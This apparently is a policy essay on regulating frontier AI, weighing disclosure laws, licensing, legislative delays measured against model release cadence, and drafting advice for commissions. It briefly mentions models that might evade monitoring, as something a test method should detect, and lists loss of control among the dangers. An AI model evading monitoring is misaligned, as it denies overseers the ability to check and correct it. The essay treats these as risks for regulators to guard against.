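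Anthropic wants the government to be able to block models, but its draft bill would keep that power narrow. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Companies' support in principle is also weak evidence of how they will lobby over the details. California legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

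### Months of lawmaking and months between models

Frontier AI is worst placed on speed. Anthropic gave Mythos a restricted release in April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in June, and Google began releasing its Gemini 4 models in mid-October. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google had released four by 18 November, about one every eleven days. Those four belong to one family, so a more cautious estimate is that the leading developers together produce a major new model every three months.

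| Recommendation | Months from event to report | Months from report to law | Months from law to first duty | New models between report and duty, at one every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety cases, Britain | 28 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Municipal water licences, Ontario | 24 | 7 | 67 | 25 |
| Cyber incident reporting, United States | No single event | 24 | 57 so far | 27 so far |
| Frontier AI disclosure, California | No disaster | 3 | 3 | 2 |

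The Ontario row uses the ministry's planned date for the first applications. The last column shows how many models AI developers might release during a delay of the same length, at the 2026 pace.

Legislators can move faster after a disaster if they have a proposal ready. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress passed a law in 1938 that made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI, notes that Congress had favoured drug safety legislation for some time before the deaths. Even so, the law took long enough to pass that developers working at the 2026 pace could have released several frontier models in the meantime.

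A statute that listed the exact tests a model must pass would therefore probably be out of date before any developer ran them. Legislatures usually delegate such details to an agency, which worked well for offshore safety because Britain already had a suitable act. But delegation also caused most of the wait for Ontario's water licences and for the American cyber reporting rule. Agencies cannot quickly revise binding rules either because, as Khan points out, federal law requires them to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons.

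A statute would work better if it set the duty, its starting date and a usable first definition, then let an agency update the definition. Companies would have to comply on time even if the agency was late. California put the duty, date and definition in its statute, which is why the law took effect so quickly, but it did not let officials change the thresholds. The statute needs to grant the power to update explicitly, because a court may otherwise stop an agency from interpreting an old definition more broadly, as happened to the SEC.

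Licensing adds another delay, because officials have to examine each model. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 10.1 months for standard drug applications in 2018. By the end of a review that long, developers would have released about three newer models. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a deadline after which the government would treat a model's audit as approved, as it does in merger reviews.

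The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline, giving officials only 60 days to reject a drug before it was approved automatically. After the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. If an agency doesn't have enough staff to finish its reviews on time, automatic approval lets untested models through. With automatic refusal, an understaffed agency could ban new models without ever making a decision.

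### The case for licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made an early case for licensing frontier AI. It starts from three problems. A developer may miss a dangerous ability because nobody can test a general model on every possible task. Safeguards against misuse can fail because users keep looking for ways around them. Models can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, but within a week users had posted its weights on several websites.

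Punishing the developer afterwards would not solve these problems. Officials can stop a leak at a pesticide plant by closing the plant, but fining a developer does not recover stolen copies of a model's weights. This is the best argument for requiring permission in advance, and it is stronger for AI than for most industries that already need a licence.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. A release licence would come too late if somebody stole the model during training, and it would not cover a model that the company used only internally. A development licence could require good security and a risk assessment before training starts. The United States already controls some research in this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous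 pathogens must follow federal rules and accept inspections.

They did not recommend licensing the models of 2023, because they thought the burden would be out of proportion to the risk. They would require licences only if evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker measures seemed inadequate. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this evidence now exists. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws first because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. Mythos's ability to find flaws in software convinced him that the government should be able to block models that fail safety tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can with aircraft.

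Amodei has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the order he proposes, with disclosure first, is reasonable. The President's Working Group favoured the same order after LTCM, and Congress passed neither measure for more than a decade. Starting with disclosure is therefore safe only if someone keeps checking whether it is enough.

*Certified Safe* describes how an approval system based on the FAA's could work. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above a computing threshold. Officials would check the developer's security and its forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and officials would verify the results before approving the model for particular uses,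 with safety duties that continued after release.

The plan suits the way developers already train models, but *Certified Safe* acknowledges that it has serious gaps. A company might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements or design a reliable experiment for each.

### The case against licensing

Guha and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could do this work. It would lack agreed tests, and because developers change their models often, it would have to decide which updates needed a new licence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some experience with this problem from medical devices that use AI. It had approved 950 of them by August 2024, and it has begun to approve some future updates in advance. But a device that reads scans has a defined task, so officials can tell whether an update has made it worse, which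 would be much harder with a general model.

Guha and colleagues also question whether models are the right target. They found that Wikipedia's pointers on making a pandemic pathogen were much like those chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise, so controlling laboratories and materials might do more good. As models have improved, this objection has weakened more than the one about missing standards. For example, Anthropic warned about biological weapons in 2025, and Mythos reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems in 2026.

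**Regulatory expertise.** Officials who know less than the companies they regulate may end up relying on those companies, and an agency would struggle to match AI companies' salaries. The small number of developers makes this gap in expertise easier to close. Khan argues that with about five laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors.

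**Incumbents.** Guha and colleagues share the worry that licensing favours big companies, and cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion. A high licensing threshold would exempt most AI start-ups. If an application cost $10 million, it would add only 1% to the costs of a company spending $1 billion a year on AI. The cost would matter more to a company just reaching the threshold and trying to catch up with much larger rivals.

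Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries more about the regulator. He complains that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. This is unfair to Anthropic's wider proposals, which would make the agency go to court, limit it to a fixed list of violations and give companies a fast appeal (Anthropic, 2026). But each of these safeguards would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model quickly.

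**Open-weight models.** Officials could refuse a developer permission to publish a model's weights, but withdrawing permission later would achieve little, because people would already have copies. Guha and colleagues worry that restricting access would stop outsiders from finding faults. Anderljung and colleagues accept that open publication has large benefits but would delay it for the most dangerous models, just as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the company has fixed it. A delay seems justified where the danger is specific and serious, though it will be hard to know when to end the delay.

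**Foreign developers.** An American licence would not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A ten-month review would use up most or all of that lead, and a two- or three-month review between a sixth and a half of it. If a company can keep training new models during the review, the delay shortens its lead only once, because every release is late by the same amount. A compulsory wait before using one model to build the next would shorten the lead again with each generation. American companies might therefore accept a short release review more readily than a repeated pause, unless China agreed to pause too.

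Some critics would rely on disclosure and the courts instead. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would make developers publish their approach to safety and let courts compensate people for actual harm under existing law, without regulating how companies develop models. Asimov's Addendum's *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* would start with the disclosure system that Congress created for listed companies after the 1929 crash. Both approaches use existing institutions, so they could start sooner than a licensing agency. They are weakest against a catastrophe, because a court can only order payment afterwards and the company may be unable to pay, a worry the oil spill commissioners also had about small drillers.

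The risk of irreversible harm justifies requiring permission for some activities, but a general licence certifying that a model is safe would depend on tests that do not exist. Security is a better starting point for licensing. Before a company trained a very capable model, officials could inspect its defences and hire experts to try to break in. This would address theft directly without requiring agreement on every danger the model might pose. Some risk of theft would remain, because research cited in *Certified Safe* found that even large investments in security might not keep out the best-resourced states.

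### Drafting recommendations that can become law

The earlier cases support six pieces of advice for anyone drafting recommendations on AI, some much more strongly than others.

| Advice | Evidence from earlier cases | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mandate narrow | Tama's national security data and Australia's horse flu inquiry support it; the 9/11 Commission succeeded with a broad mandate | Moderate |
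| Include draft bill text | The Solarium Commission did, and SB 53 built on an earlier bill; the offshore drilling bills failed anyway | Moderate |
| Name a responsible body | The HSE took charge after Piper Alpha; Grenfell's proposed regulator still does not exist | Weak to moderate, from few cases |
| Use existing powers | Britain and the US Interior Department both acted on offshore safety this way | Strong on speed, but equally strong that later governments can undo the work |
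| Stage the duties | Ontario and Britain gave existing operators time to qualify | Moderate on making licences workable; little on helping a bill pass |
| Build in a review | Regulators corrected the Sarbanes-Oxley auditing rule without a sunset clause | Weak |

A narrow mandate would help an AI bill avoid what happened to the 269-page House draft, over which so many committees could claim jurisdiction. Anthropic's framework covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Khan points out that such a list omits fraud, discrimination and privacy, the subjects of most AI regulation. Those subjects need laws too, but a commission does not have to cover them all in the same report.

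Draft text matters partly because companies are already supplying it. Anthropic has given members of Congress a complete bill, and Romano's work suggests that legislators in a hurry will use whatever is ready. If independent experts offer only principles, Congress may start from a developer's wording. Experts should also draft the definitions, since disagreement over what counts as an incident is a major reason the cyber reporting rule has been delayed.

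A recommendation that "government should ensure adequate testing" doesn't specify who should do the work. A more useful one would be that the commerce secretary should have CAISI publish, by 1 June 2027, a method for testing whether a model can evade monitoring. An outsider could then check whether CAISI had done so. Naming an existing body also means that the other recommendations don't have to wait for a new one to be set up, a delay that has been part of the problem since Grenfell.

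CAISI could develop those methods now under its existing agreements with developers. But the expert report should also ask Congress for a statute, so that a new secretary could not end the work. Existing powers also need limits, and Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to hold orders such as the June export controls to the same standards as other AI regulation.

Disclosure can come first in a staged law, because Khan finds that companies and states have already produced usable templates. Incident reporting and security rules could start soon afterwards, followed by outside audits and finally licences for the most dangerous activities. The statute should give each stage a date or a trigger, such as the publication of a test method. Otherwise companies can lobby to postpone the later stages indefinitely, as has happened with the expanded reporting form for hedge funds. Congress should not override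 state laws until the federal rules work. Khan warns that if it does so earlier, developers could spend years under neither state nor federal rules.

Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers. This seems sensible because AI is changing quickly, although none of the older cases properly tested a yearly review. The duties should stay in force during the review, whereas under a sunset clause they would expire unless renewed.

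### The danger of waiting for a crisis

Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, expects overcoming a presidential veto to take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He urges people to draft good legislation now so it is ready. Tama's data and the history of the Hart-Rudman Commission support this advice.

But the first AI disaster might do too much damage for a later law to help. In 1937 the FDA recovered the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous medicine by sending out nearly all its inspectors and chemists. No agency could be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen AI model. A crisis is also a bad time to write a careful law. Wiblin predicts that angry politicians might want to interfere with AI companies for its own sake, and that the typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI than those involved today.

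California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws without waiting for a disaster, and the November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Agenda commissions, which are set up without a crisis, also had a fair record in Tama's data. But none of the three states' laws requires licensing. Britain's safety cases, Ontario's water licences and America's drug approvals all came after people had died, so the older cases give much less reason to expect a licensing law than a disclosure law before a disaster.
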